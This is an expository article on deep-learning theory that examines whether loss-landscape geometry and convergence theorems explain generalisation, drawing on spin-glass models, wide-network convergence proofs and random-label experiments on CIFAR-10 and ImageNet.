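# Loss-landscape geometry and generalisation in deep learning: do optimisation results explain test performance?

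## Training loss, test loss and the loss landscape

The loss landscape of a neural network is its training loss as a function of all its weights. A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside it, often millions or billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a fixed collection of examples are close to the right answers. People who use the network care about how well it performs on inputs outside that collection, and good performance on those is called generalisation. Researchers have long hoped to explain generalisation by features of the landscape, such as how good its low points are, how flat it is around them, and how easily training reaches them. Whether such features can explain it is an open and much disputed question.

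### Two losses and the gap between them

A loss function ℓ measures how wrong one output is. It might be the squared distance from the right answer, or simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. For a network f with weights θ and n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the training loss is the average

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

The expected loss is the same average taken over the whole population that the training examples came from. Nobody can compute it, so practitioners keep some examples out of training and average the loss over those. The result is the test loss, an estimate of the expected loss. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, define the generalisation gap as expected loss minus training loss. Rearranged, and with the test loss standing in for the expected loss, the definition reads

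test loss = training loss + generalisation gap.

Test loss equals training loss plus the generalisation gap for any weights, so this identity explains nothing by itself. It is useful for sorting results by which term they concern. For example, a proof that a training method reaches zero training loss implies that the test loss equals the gap, but does not determine how large the gap is.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses another standard split, which is easy to confuse with this one. It divides error into approximation error (what no network of the chosen kind can represent), statistical error (the effect of having a finite sample) and optimisation error (how far training ends above the lowest training loss available). Optimisation error differs from training loss, because a network too small for its task can have a high training loss with no optimisation error.

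The test loss is more trustworthy than the training loss. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* describes test error as an ordinary estimate of a mean and training error as a biased estimate, because the network depends on the examples used to train it. If the network is fixed in advance, it has the same chance of making an error on each of n fresh examples, independently of the others. Hardt and Recht apply Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.2 percentage points.

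Practitioners usually also need a third set of examples, the validation set, to choose settings that training does not, such as the number of layers or the size of the training steps. They train a candidate network for each setting, compare the candidates on the validation set, and use the test set once, on the winner. The winner's validation score is on average slightly too good, because picking the best score favours candidates that were lucky on those examples. For the best of 1,000 candidates on 10,000 validation examples, the same inequality gives a margin of about 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 for a single network. The same problem arises when a whole field uses one test set for years, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) warns that researchers may overfit to it.

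Training also selects among candidates, but far more of them. A network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. With that many settings and 50,000 training examples, the formula bounds the gap in error rate by roughly 19, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Counting weights therefore gives no guarantee for a network of ordinary size. Any useful guarantee must use more specific information about the solution or the data.

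### Moving through the landscape

With only two weights the landscape is easy to picture: the weights are coordinates on a map and the training loss is the height of the ground. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps the other way,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where η is the learning rate, or step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves work by computing each gradient on a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training often takes many.

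Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero. Such a point is a local minimum if no nearby weights give a lower loss, and a global minimum if no weights anywhere do. At a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. In linear regression the loss landscape is convex, so every local minimum is global. The loss landscape of a deep network is not convex. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that, on the classical view, SGD should get stuck in poor local minima, but in practice it mostly does not.

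The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes the curvature at a point. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each one's eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. Moving a small distance ε along an eigenvector from a point where the gradient is zero changes the loss by about ½λε². If every eigenvalue at such a point is positive, the point is a local minimum, and if the signs are mixed, it is a saddle. An eigenvalue of zero means that the loss is flat in that direction, to second order. Huang and Deng (2026) report in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that experiments on trained networks consistently show a few large eigenvalues and a broad mass of them near zero, so the loss curves sharply in a few directions and very little in most.

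Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, and a flat minimum is one with low sharpness. There are several measures of sharpness, such as the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian, and they can disagree. The usual argument that flat minima generalise well is that a solution which tolerates imprecise weights must be simple. This may be right, but it needs more support, because sharpness describes the effect of changing the weights on the same examples, while generalisation concerns how a network with fixed weights performs on new examples.

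### Many solutions with zero training loss

A network is overparameterised when it has more weights than training examples, often many times more. Such a network can usually interpolate, meaning fit every training example exactly, and can do so in many ways.

Solutions with the same training loss and the same curvature in the loss landscape can generalise differently. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with input (1, 1) and answer 2. The training loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all lie on that line, but on the new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 2 and 5. The Hessian is the same at all three, with eigenvalue 4 across the line and 0 along it.

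In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) showed that when a network has more weights than data points, its global minima usually form a high-dimensional surface rather than a set of isolated points. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) shows that, for squared loss and smooth activation functions (the non-linear step inside each neuron), the zero-loss set generically has dimension d − bn, where d is the number of weights, b the number of outputs and n the number of examples. A network with 1.65 million weights, ten outputs and 50,000 examples would therefore have a zero-loss surface of about 1.15 million dimensions. The theorem allows this surface to be empty, and the proof that it is not empty covers networks whose last hidden layer has more neurons than there are examples.

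Some of these solutions are duplicates, with different weights but the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged. One is swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections. Another is doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it, which works if the neuron uses the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Duplicates have identical test loss, so the solutions that matter for generalisation are those that agree on the training examples and disagree elsewhere, as (1, 1) and (2, 0) do above.

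In classification, the usual logistic loss never reaches zero at finite weights and only tends to zero as the weights grow (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). So interpolation in that setting generally means predicting every training label correctly.

### Underfitting and overfitting

A network underfits when it does poorly even on its training examples, and overfits when it does well on them but poorly on new ones. Dive into Deep Learning's *Model Selection, Underfitting, and Overfitting* gives the example of predicting dementia from genetic markers. Almost everyone's genes are unique, so a model could memorise each training patient's diagnosis without learning anything that helps it diagnose new patients. The error rates below are invented, for a task with ten classes.

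| Network | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underfits | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
| Interpolates and generalises | 0% | 14% | 14 points |
| Interpolates and overfits | 0% | 45% | 45 points |

The underfitting network has the smallest gap but is still a poor classifier, so a small gap indicates good test performance only when training error is also low. The two interpolating networks have the same training error, so any difference in their test error equals the difference in their gaps.

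As a model grows, its test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. The traditional account predicts only the first fall and the rise, which form a U, and textbooks used to treat interpolation, or fitting the training data exactly, as a warning sign. Lavie and colleagues demonstrate double descent by fitting polynomials of increasing degree to noisy samples of a curve. Test error peaks where the number of coefficients equals the number of samples, then falls again. Training error reaches zero at the peak and stays there, so the whole second fall happens at constant training loss. The pattern is not universal, and Hardt and Recht note that test error often just keeps falling as models grow.

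### Explicit regularisation and implicit bias

Training loss does not determine which interpolating solution training reaches, so something else must. One candidate is explicit regularisation, an addition to training meant to improve test performance. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights by replacing L(θ) with L(θ) + λ‖θ‖², where λ is now a constant chosen in advance. Data augmentation alters the training examples, for instance by cropping images at random. Hardt and Recht report that Inception, an image classifier, reached 89.05% test accuracy with both additions on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. With neither, it still reached 85.75%, so most of its test accuracy did not depend on them. Training accuracy was 100% in both cases.

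Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others with the same training loss. In the two-weight example, for instance, the gradient always points along (1, 1), so gradient descent from (0, 0) raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1). From (1, −1) it stops at (2, 0). Vardi explains that in linear regression generally, gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps converges to the zero-loss solution nearest its starting point, even though the loss has no term for distance from that point.

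The way the model represents its input can also affect test error. In the polynomial example, Lavie and colleagues rescaled the polynomials, which leaves the set of available curves unchanged but changes how large the weights on high-degree terms need to be. This affected test error only when there were more coefficients than samples, because with fewer there was only one best fit.

Papers differ on which methods count as implicit regularisation. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and early stopping, which ends training before the loss has settled, are explicit by the definition above because they are added deliberately. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, class both as implicit and set out to estimate the penalty that would have the same effect. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*,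 found that the finite steps of gradient descent act like an implicit penalty on large gradients, and that the same penalty can be made explicit by adding it to the loss.

### Three questions

Discussions of why deep learning works often run together three questions:

1. Can training reach a low training loss?
2. Which of the low-loss solutions does it reach?
3. How well does that solution do on new data?

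Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, complains that people confuse the question of whether optimisation succeeds with the question of which interpolating function it reaches, and adds that conclusions about test error need further assumptions. Similarly, Hardt and Recht argue that proving that SGD converges would not necessarily explain much about why the resulting model generalises.

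Theorists can answer all three questions in some simple cases. Vardi describes one, a linear classifier with more input dimensions than training examples and two classes that a flat boundary can separate. Gradient descent with tiny steps drives the logistic loss towards zero. Infinitely many boundaries separate the training examples, only some of which generalise. Soudry and colleagues proved that training tends to the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance from the nearest example. Separate theory bounds the test error of classifiers with large margins. Vardi cautions that it remains unclear whether bounds of this type are tight enough to explain what happens in practice for deep networks.

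Even in the linear case, the last step depends on the data. The margin bounds that Hardt and Recht derive are proportional to D/(γ√n), where D is the size of the largest input, γ is the margin and n is the number of training examples. If the two classes nearly touch, training still converges and tends to the widest margin available, but γ may be so small that the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

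## What theorems about training landscapes prove and leave out

Most theorems about loss landscapes concern whether training can reach a low training loss. Some show that poor local minima are rare or absent, and others show that gradient descent reaches zero training loss from a random start. Conclusions about test error also require information about unseen data, so it matters whether and where each theorem introduces any.

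### Neural networks as spin glasses

The small neural networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s had a reputation for being unreliable to train. Researchers who later trained larger ones noticed that repeated runs ended at different weights but did about equally well on test data. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to explain this with the theory of spin glasses, which are magnets with irregularly aligned spins.

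They began by writing a ReLU network as a sum over paths. A path runs from one input, through one neuron in each layer, to the output. Each path contributes nothing if a ReLU on it outputs zero, and otherwise the input at its start multiplied by all the weights along it. For a network with one output and H layers of weights,

Y = q Σᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ⁽¹⁾ wᵢⱼ⁽²⁾ ⋯ wᵢⱼ⁽ᴴ⁾.

Here i indexes the inputs and j indexes the paths that start at input i. Xᵢⱼ is the value of that input, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the path is active and 0 if some ReLU blocks it, and q is a constant. Paths far outnumber weights. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons has 300,500 weights and 25 million paths.

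So far the formula is exact, but nobody knows how to analyse it directly, so Choromanska and colleagues simplified it. They assumed that every Xᵢⱼ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, although in a real network all the paths from one input share its value. They also assumed that each path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs. Their redundancy assumption is that a network with far fewer distinct weights would make nearly the same predictions. To support this, they restricted the weights of a small network to three possible values and lost less than 2.5% in accuracy. They also assumed uniformity, meaning that the distinct weights are spread evenly through the network, so that every product of H of them occurs about equally often. Finally, they fixed the average squared weight, which confines the weights to a sphere.

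With these assumptions the loss becomes, apart from constants,

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X(i₁,…,i_H) w(i₁) w(i₂) ⋯ w(i_H),

where Λ is the number of distinct weights and the sum runs over all ordered choices of H of them. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, and Auffinger and colleagues had already worked out where the critical points of that function lie when Λ is large. (A critical point is any point where the gradient is zero.) Almost none lie below a level −ΛE₀, which is therefore the approximate height of the global minimum. All the local minima, and all the saddle points with only a few downward directions, lie in a band between −ΛE₀ and −ΛE∞, where E∞ = 2√((H−1)/H). Critical points above the band are almost certainly saddles with many downward directions. Inside the band, the number of critical points grows exponentially with Λ, and the local minima increasingly outnumber the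 saddles.

A training method that can escape saddles with many downward directions should therefore end in the band. Reaching the global minimum from there is much harder, because the barriers in between grow with Λ. Choromanska and colleagues estimated that crossing them takes exponentially long.

Neither unseen data nor the labels affect this model. For one of its two losses, the true label is either S or −S, where S is the largest output the network can produce, so the loss for an output Y is either S − Y or S + Y. The model assumes inputs are as likely to be negative as positive, so both expressions have the same distribution and the label drops out. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, objected that the resulting loss takes the same values whatever the training labels are, and that the ReLU's non-linearity has also disappeared.

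Adding test data to the model shows why it gives no information about test error. The natural test set is a new, independent draw of the X's. At any fixed weights, the expected value of L on the new draw is zero, because every X has mean zero. This holds at the global minimum and at a random point on the sphere alike. Taken literally, the model describes a problem in which there is nothing to learn, and its low minima only fit noise.

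### Training and test loss within the band

Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD ends in the band and that the minima there have low test error, but they did not claim to have proved anything about test error. They tested the conjecture on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with each image shrunk to 10×10 pixels. They trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, starting from random weights and training for 200 epochs. They also ran gradient descent on simulated spin glasses from 1,000 starting points per size.

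The final losses of both the networks and the spin glasses became more similar as size increased. Networks sometimes ended at poor solutions when they were small, but rarely when they were large. The spin glasses ended near the top of the band. To check that the networks had not stopped at poor saddles, Choromanska and colleagues computed Hessians for the smaller ones and found that only around 1% of the eigenvalues were negative.

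They then measured the correlation between training loss and test loss across the 1,000 networks of each size. It was 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons, 0.69 with 50, 0.60 with 100, 0.53 with 250 and 0.41 with 500. They concluded that searching for the global minimum is of little use for generalisation, and said elsewhere in the paper that it may lead to overfitting.

The first conclusion is reasonable for the solutions they compared. If 1,000 runs end at nearly the same training loss, choosing the lowest can gain little. But the falling correlation adds less support than it appears to, because a correlation depends on how widely the values are spread. Suppose test loss equals training loss plus a constant plus independent noise, so that every reduction in training loss reduces test loss by the same amount. The correlation then depends only on the spread of the training losses divided by the spread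 of the noise. A ratio of 1.17 gives a correlation of 0.76, and a ratio of 0.45 gives 0.41. Narrowing the band of training losses by a factor of 2.6 relative to the noise would therefore produce the whole observed fall, with no change in how much training loss matters. The spin-glass theory itself gives reason to expect such narrowing.

The evidence for overfitting is weaker still. All five correlations are positive, so networks with lower training loss tended to do better on test data, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. None of the runs was known to have reached the global minimum, so the experiment could not show whether networks overfit there. The largest networks had about 55,000 weights, fewer than MNIST's 60,000 training images, so they are also a poor guide to overparameterised networks. The Inception networks described earlier interpolated their training data and still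 generalised well.

A narrow band of test losses would also leave unsolved the main puzzle of why all the runs do well on new data. It would explain only why one run is about as good as another.

### Tests of the spin-glass assumptions

In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021) examined the assumption they considered least plausible, that paths switch on and off independently of the data. In a real network, the input and the weights completely determine which ReLUs are active. The question is whether treating this switching as random is a harmless approximation.

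If the assumption holds, every neuron should be active on about the same share of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, those shares should differ between neurons by a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. Baskerville and colleagues measured the shares in fully connected and convolutional networks, with random weights and after training to at least 97% test accuracy, on both random inputs and MNIST digits. The shares were tightly clustered in fully connected ReLU networks with random weights and random inputs, but the researchers called the variance "undeniably large" in the other ReLU cases. The assumption did better on a second check, which found that the share of neurons active on a given input usually varied little from one input to the next. They concluded that the assumption is less unreasonable than it sounds, particularly before training, but that some realistic networks clearly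 violate it.

Baskerville and colleagues also extended the derivation from ReLU to general activation functions and found almost the same band of critical points. The original result is therefore not specific to ReLU, but the theory barely reflects the large difference that the choice of activation function can make to training in practice. They note another mismatch with trained networks, whose Hessians have a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, while the eigenvalues of a spin glass's Hessian follow a smooth semicircular distribution.

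The model can still be useful, and they note that physicists have often learned from unrealistic models of complicated systems. But the band describes training loss at best approximately, and the evidence connecting it to test error is the MNIST experiment.

### Networks without poor local minima

Kawaguchi proved a stronger result under far weaker assumptions, but for a simpler network, the deep linear network. It has no activation functions, so its output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input, W_(H+1) W_H ⋯ W₁x. It can represent only linear functions, but its training loss is not convex in the weights because the weights multiply each other.

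Kawaguchi proved that, for squared loss and any depth and layer widths, every local minimum of such a network is global and every other critical point is a saddle. This settled a conjecture that Baldi and Hornik published in 1989. The result requires XXᵀ and XYᵀ to have full rank, where X is the matrix of inputs and Y the matrix of labels, with one column per example. It also requires that the network have no more outputs than inputs and that the matrix YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ have distinct eigenvalues. Ordinary data sets with enough examples usually satisfy these conditions.

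Depth does introduce a worse kind of saddle, one without negative curvature. A network that multiplies two numbers, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², has a saddle at (0, 0), where the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The loss decreases along the eigenvector for −1. With three numbers and loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², the origin is still a saddle, but every entry of the Hessian there is zero, so curvature doesn't indicate which directions lead down. Kawaguchi showed that such saddles exist in every linear network with two or more hidden layers, but not in those with only one.

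The theorem concerns only training data, but its conditions have an implication for test error. When XXᵀ has full rank, exactly one linear function fits the training data best. If the hidden layers are wide enough to represent it, every global minimum computes that function. If they are too narrow, the eigenvalue condition ensures that there is still only one best function of the permitted rank. Every local minimum is global, so the test loss is the same whichever one training reaches.

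That common test loss can still be high or low. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed in d = 100 dimensions, the true relation is linear, and the label noise has variance σ². For a network wide enough to represent the least-squares fit to n examples, the standard formula gives an expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of σ²d/(n − d − 1). This is 100σ² for n = 102 and 0.1σ² for n = 1,101. The error is a thousand times larger in the first case, although neither landscape has poor local minima.

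Kawaguchi extended the theorem to ReLU networks by keeping two of the spin-glass model's assumptions: that all paths are active with the same probability, and that their activity is independent of the inputs and weights. Averaging over the activity then turns the ReLU network into a linear one. The labels stay in the loss this time, but the trained networks that Baskerville and colleagues tested violated the independence assumption. Kawaguchi acknowledged that the theory did not yet apply directly to practice.

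### Convergence proofs for very wide networks

Gradient descent may fail even on a landscape without poor local minima. It might stall near a saddle without negative curvature, and ReLU networks add another difficulty because their loss has kinks where the gradient is undefined. Soudry and Carmon proved that in a wide enough network with one hidden layer, every local minimum where the loss is differentiable has zero training error. But Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that it is hard to show that gradient descent ends at such a point.

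Du, Poczós and colleagues avoided the problem by following the predictions instead of the weights. They considered a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and trained the weights into those neurons. Let u be the list of its predictions on the n training inputs and y the list of labels. In the limit of tiny steps, the predictions change according to

du/dt = H(t)(y − u),

where H(t) is an n×n matrix. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of the two predictions with respect to the weights, so it measures how much a step that changes one prediction also changes the other. If the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above some positive number, the error y − u shrinks exponentially.

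The proof shows that in a wide network it does. At random initialisation, H is close to a fixed matrix that depends only on the training inputs, and that matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue λ₀ if no two inputs are parallel. During training, each neuron's weights move by an amount proportional to 1/√m, so in a very wide network each neuron barely changes, but together the neurons change the output enough to fit the data. Few ReLUs switch on or off, so H hardly changes and the error keeps shrinking. For ordinary gradient descent with a small enough learning rate η, the squared error falls by at least a factor of 1 − ηλ₀/2 at each step.

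The theorem rules out parallel inputs because the network has no bias terms. Doubling an input therefore doubles the output, so the network could not fit arbitrary labels on both x and 2x.

Two other groups proved similar results for deep networks. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers networks with smooth activation functions, including residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) covers ReLU networks trained with either gradient descent or SGD.

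| Proof | Network | Training inputs | Labels | Neurons per layer for n examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, shallow | One hidden layer, ReLU | No two parallel | Bounded | Order n⁶ |
| Du and colleagues, deep | ResNet, smooth activation | Not degenerate | Bounded | Order n⁴ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | Every pair at least δ apart | Bounded | Polynomial in n, depth and 1/δ |

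The proofs assume enormous widths. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸ neurons, before counting the constants and the dependence on λ₀. For fully connected networks, the bound of Du, Lee and colleagues also grows exponentially with depth. These widths are sufficient for reaching zero training error, but real networks reach it with far fewer neurons, so the proofs may not describe how real networks do it.

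Allen-Zhu and colleagues also showed why the landscape allows convergence. Within a certain distance of the random start, the squared length of the gradient is at least proportional to the training loss. The gradient therefore cannot vanish there unless the loss is zero, which rules out saddles and poor local minima. Practical training often moves the weights farther than the theorem allows, but when the researchers plotted the loss around the path of SGD on CIFAR-10, the gradient remained large enough to keep lowering the loss.

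The condition on the labels matters most for generalisation. The labels must be bounded, but they need not be related to the inputs. Du, Póczos and colleagues illustrated their theorem with 1,000 random inputs whose labels they drew independently from a standard normal distribution, and wider networks fitted these labels faster. No model can predict such labels on new examples better than one that always predicts zero, which has an expected squared error of 1. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, had already found that ordinary image classifiers can fit random labels too.

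A theorem that guarantees zero training loss whether or not the labels are meaningful cannot by itself imply low test loss. Du, Lee and colleagues listed test loss as a problem for future work, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues said that their paper did not explicitly cover generalisation to test data.

They did indicate how one might get there. Close to its starting weights θ₀, a very wide network is almost a linear function of its weights,

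f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients for two inputs, taken at θ₀. It measures the similarity between inputs and determines how fitting one example changes the prediction on another. Allen-Zhu and colleagues argued that networks in this regime generalise at least as well as the kernel. How well the kernel generalises depends on the data. A few examples may be enough if inputs that are similar under the kernel tend to have similar labels, but no number of examples will help if the labels are random.

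Some theorems link training to test performance by making assumptions about the data. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a result by Li and Liang that, for networks with one hidden layer, high training accuracy carries over to test data if the data has enough structure, such as well-separated groups. Du, Poczós and colleagues describe another family of proofs, which assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and that a hidden network of the same kind produced the labels. Under these assumptions, which they considered unrealistic, reaching the global minimum amounts to recovering the hidden network, so optimisation does explain test performance.

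### A linear model with two weights

Since very wide networks behave almost like linear models, the earlier model with two weights can show how much zero training loss leaves open. Suppose now that the right answer is always the first of the two inputs, so the true weights are (1, 0). The training set is a single example with x = (1, 1) and y = 1, and the loss is

L(w) = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

As before, the loss is zero along a line, here w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the Hessian is the same everywhere, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The error on a new input is (w₁ − 1)x₁ + w₂x₂. If the entries of the test inputs are independent standard normal variables, the expected squared error is (w₁ − 1)² + w₂².

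| Weights | Training loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Squared length of weights | Expected squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 2 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (3, −2) | 0 | 2 and 0 | 13 | 8 |

Gradient descent again changes both weights equally, so from (0, 0) it converges to the middle row. With a learning rate of 0.25, both weights go from 0 to 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375, approaching 0.5. From (5, 0), it converges to (3, −2). The training error halves at every step in both cases, so the speed of optimisation does not show which solution is better.

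The same holds for linear models of any size. Let X now be the matrix with one training input per row, and let L(w) = ‖Xw − y‖²/(2n). The Hessian is XᵀX/n, which involves neither the weights nor the labels. Moreover, if w fits the data exactly, then for any change v in the weights

L(w + v) = ‖Xv‖²/(2n).

The loss landscape therefore has the same shape around every interpolating solution, at every distance and in every direction. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues and the greatest rise in loss within a given radius are the same for all these solutions, however much their test errors differ.

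Adaptive sharpness is an exception, because it scales the change in each weight to that weight's size. If the vector of relative changes has length at most ρ, the largest rise in loss in the two-weight example is ½ρ²(w₁² + w₂²). By this measure, (0.5, 0.5) is the flattest of the three solutions, flatter than the true weights (1, 0). In nonlinear networks the Hessian can vary between solutions, so flatness is more likely to be informative there.

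Gradient descent on a linear model ends at the solution nearest its starting point. If it starts from zero, that is the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Zhang and colleagues note that SGD on linear models likewise converges to a solution with small norm. Every step adds a multiple of some training input, so the weights remain a combination of training inputs. Any other interpolating solution differs from the one training reaches by some v with Xv = 0, which is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to the weights. By Pythagoras, adding v makes the weight vector longer.

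Whether the shortest solution generalises well depends on the true weights. If they had been (0.5, 0.5), the training example would still have been x = (1, 1) with y = 1, so the loss, the Hessian and the path of gradient descent would have been the same. But the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero would have had no test error, and (1, 0) would have had a test error of 0.5.

For test inputs of the kind used above and labels without noise, the expected squared error of the shortest solution equals the squared length of the part of the true weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. In the example, that part is (0.5, −0.5). With 1,000 random training inputs of the same kind in 10,000 dimensions, the perpendicular part accounts for an average of 90% of the squared length of the true weights. Gradient descent therefore fits the training data perfectly but on average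 has 90% of the test error of a model that always predicts zero. The same number of examples would give a small error if the true weights lay mostly in directions that the training inputs cover.

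## Networks that fit random labels

The convergence theorems for very wide networks guarantee zero training loss whatever the labels are. Zhang and colleagues showed experimentally that much the same is true of networks of ordinary size. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane" throughout training, and then trained the network as usual.

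### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues trained five networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, without weight decay, data augmentation or dropout. They used the same learning rate and other settings for true and random labels. The five included Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks and apply the same small filters all over an image. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over each batch.

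| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 100% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
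| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Replacing the true labels with random ones left the small Inception network's training accuracy at 100% but raised its generalisation gap from 14 points to 90. Its test accuracy was therefore 10%, the score expected from guessing. Architecture also affects test accuracy when training accuracy is equal. With true labels, all five networks fitted every training image, but their test accuracies differed by up to 35 points.

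Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling, but then fell quickly. The networks could also fit images with shuffled pixels, and even images of pure Gaussian noise. They started fitting noise images sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do.

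In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. Training error was zero at every level of corruption, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The networks therefore learned whatever signal remained in the labels while memorising the wrong ones.

ImageNet is a much larger task, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any retuning of its settings. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected by chance.

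Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. They first project the inputs onto a line, chosen so that no two land in the same place. They then set one neuron's threshold just below each input, so that the first neuron responds to all the inputs, the second to all but the lowest, and so on. The output weights can then be set one at a time, each correcting the prediction for the next input without changing the earlier ones. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28×28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, compared with 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

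### Training without regularisers

To test whether commonly used regularisers explain why networks generalise, Zhang and colleagues trained the ImageNet network on true labels with different regularisers switched on.

| Data augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| Yes | No | No | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| No | No | Yes | 90.60% | 67.18% |
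| No | No | No | 99.53% | 59.80% |

These figures are based only on the network's first guess for each image. Removing all three regularisers lowered test accuracy by 18 points, a large drop, but 59.80% is still about 600 times the chance rate. The network without regularisers had the highest training accuracy of the four and the lowest test accuracy.

Augmentation alone added 13 points, and weight decay alone added 7. The table does not isolate the effect of dropout, because no two rows differ only in dropout. The first row used both dropout and weight decay and the second used neither, so the table does not show how much of the 4.89-point difference came from each. With random labels, Zhang and colleagues did train two networks that differed only in dropout, but both scored at chance on test images, so comparing them does not show how dropout affects generalisation.

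Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. It also does not reliably prevent memorisation, since the ImageNet network fitted 91.18% of random labels even with dropout and weight decay. However, AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay failed to converge on random labels, though it fitted all the true ones.

### The argument from random labels

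The experiment supports a short argument about what optimisation results can explain.

1. The same network, trained in the same way on the same images, reaches zero or nearly zero training error with true labels and with random labels.
2. With random labels, no classifier can be expected to beat chance on new examples.
3. If a set of facts guarantees low test error, it does so wherever those facts hold.

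Facts that hold for both true and random labels therefore cannot by themselves guarantee low test error. These include the architecture, the number of weights, the optimiser, the training images, the low training error and the convergence theorems. A successful explanation must also use something that differs between the two cases, such as the labels or a property of the solution that training reaches.

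This rules out explanations that rely only on the capacity of the network, meaning the range of labellings it can fit. A standard measure of capacity is Rademacher complexity,

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is randomly +1 or −1 and h ranges over the functions the network can compute, with outputs between −1 and 1. R is close to 0 if even the best h matches random signs poorly. If some h can match any signs exactly, R is 1 and the resulting bound on test error is useless. Zhang and colleagues argued that their networks are close to this extreme.

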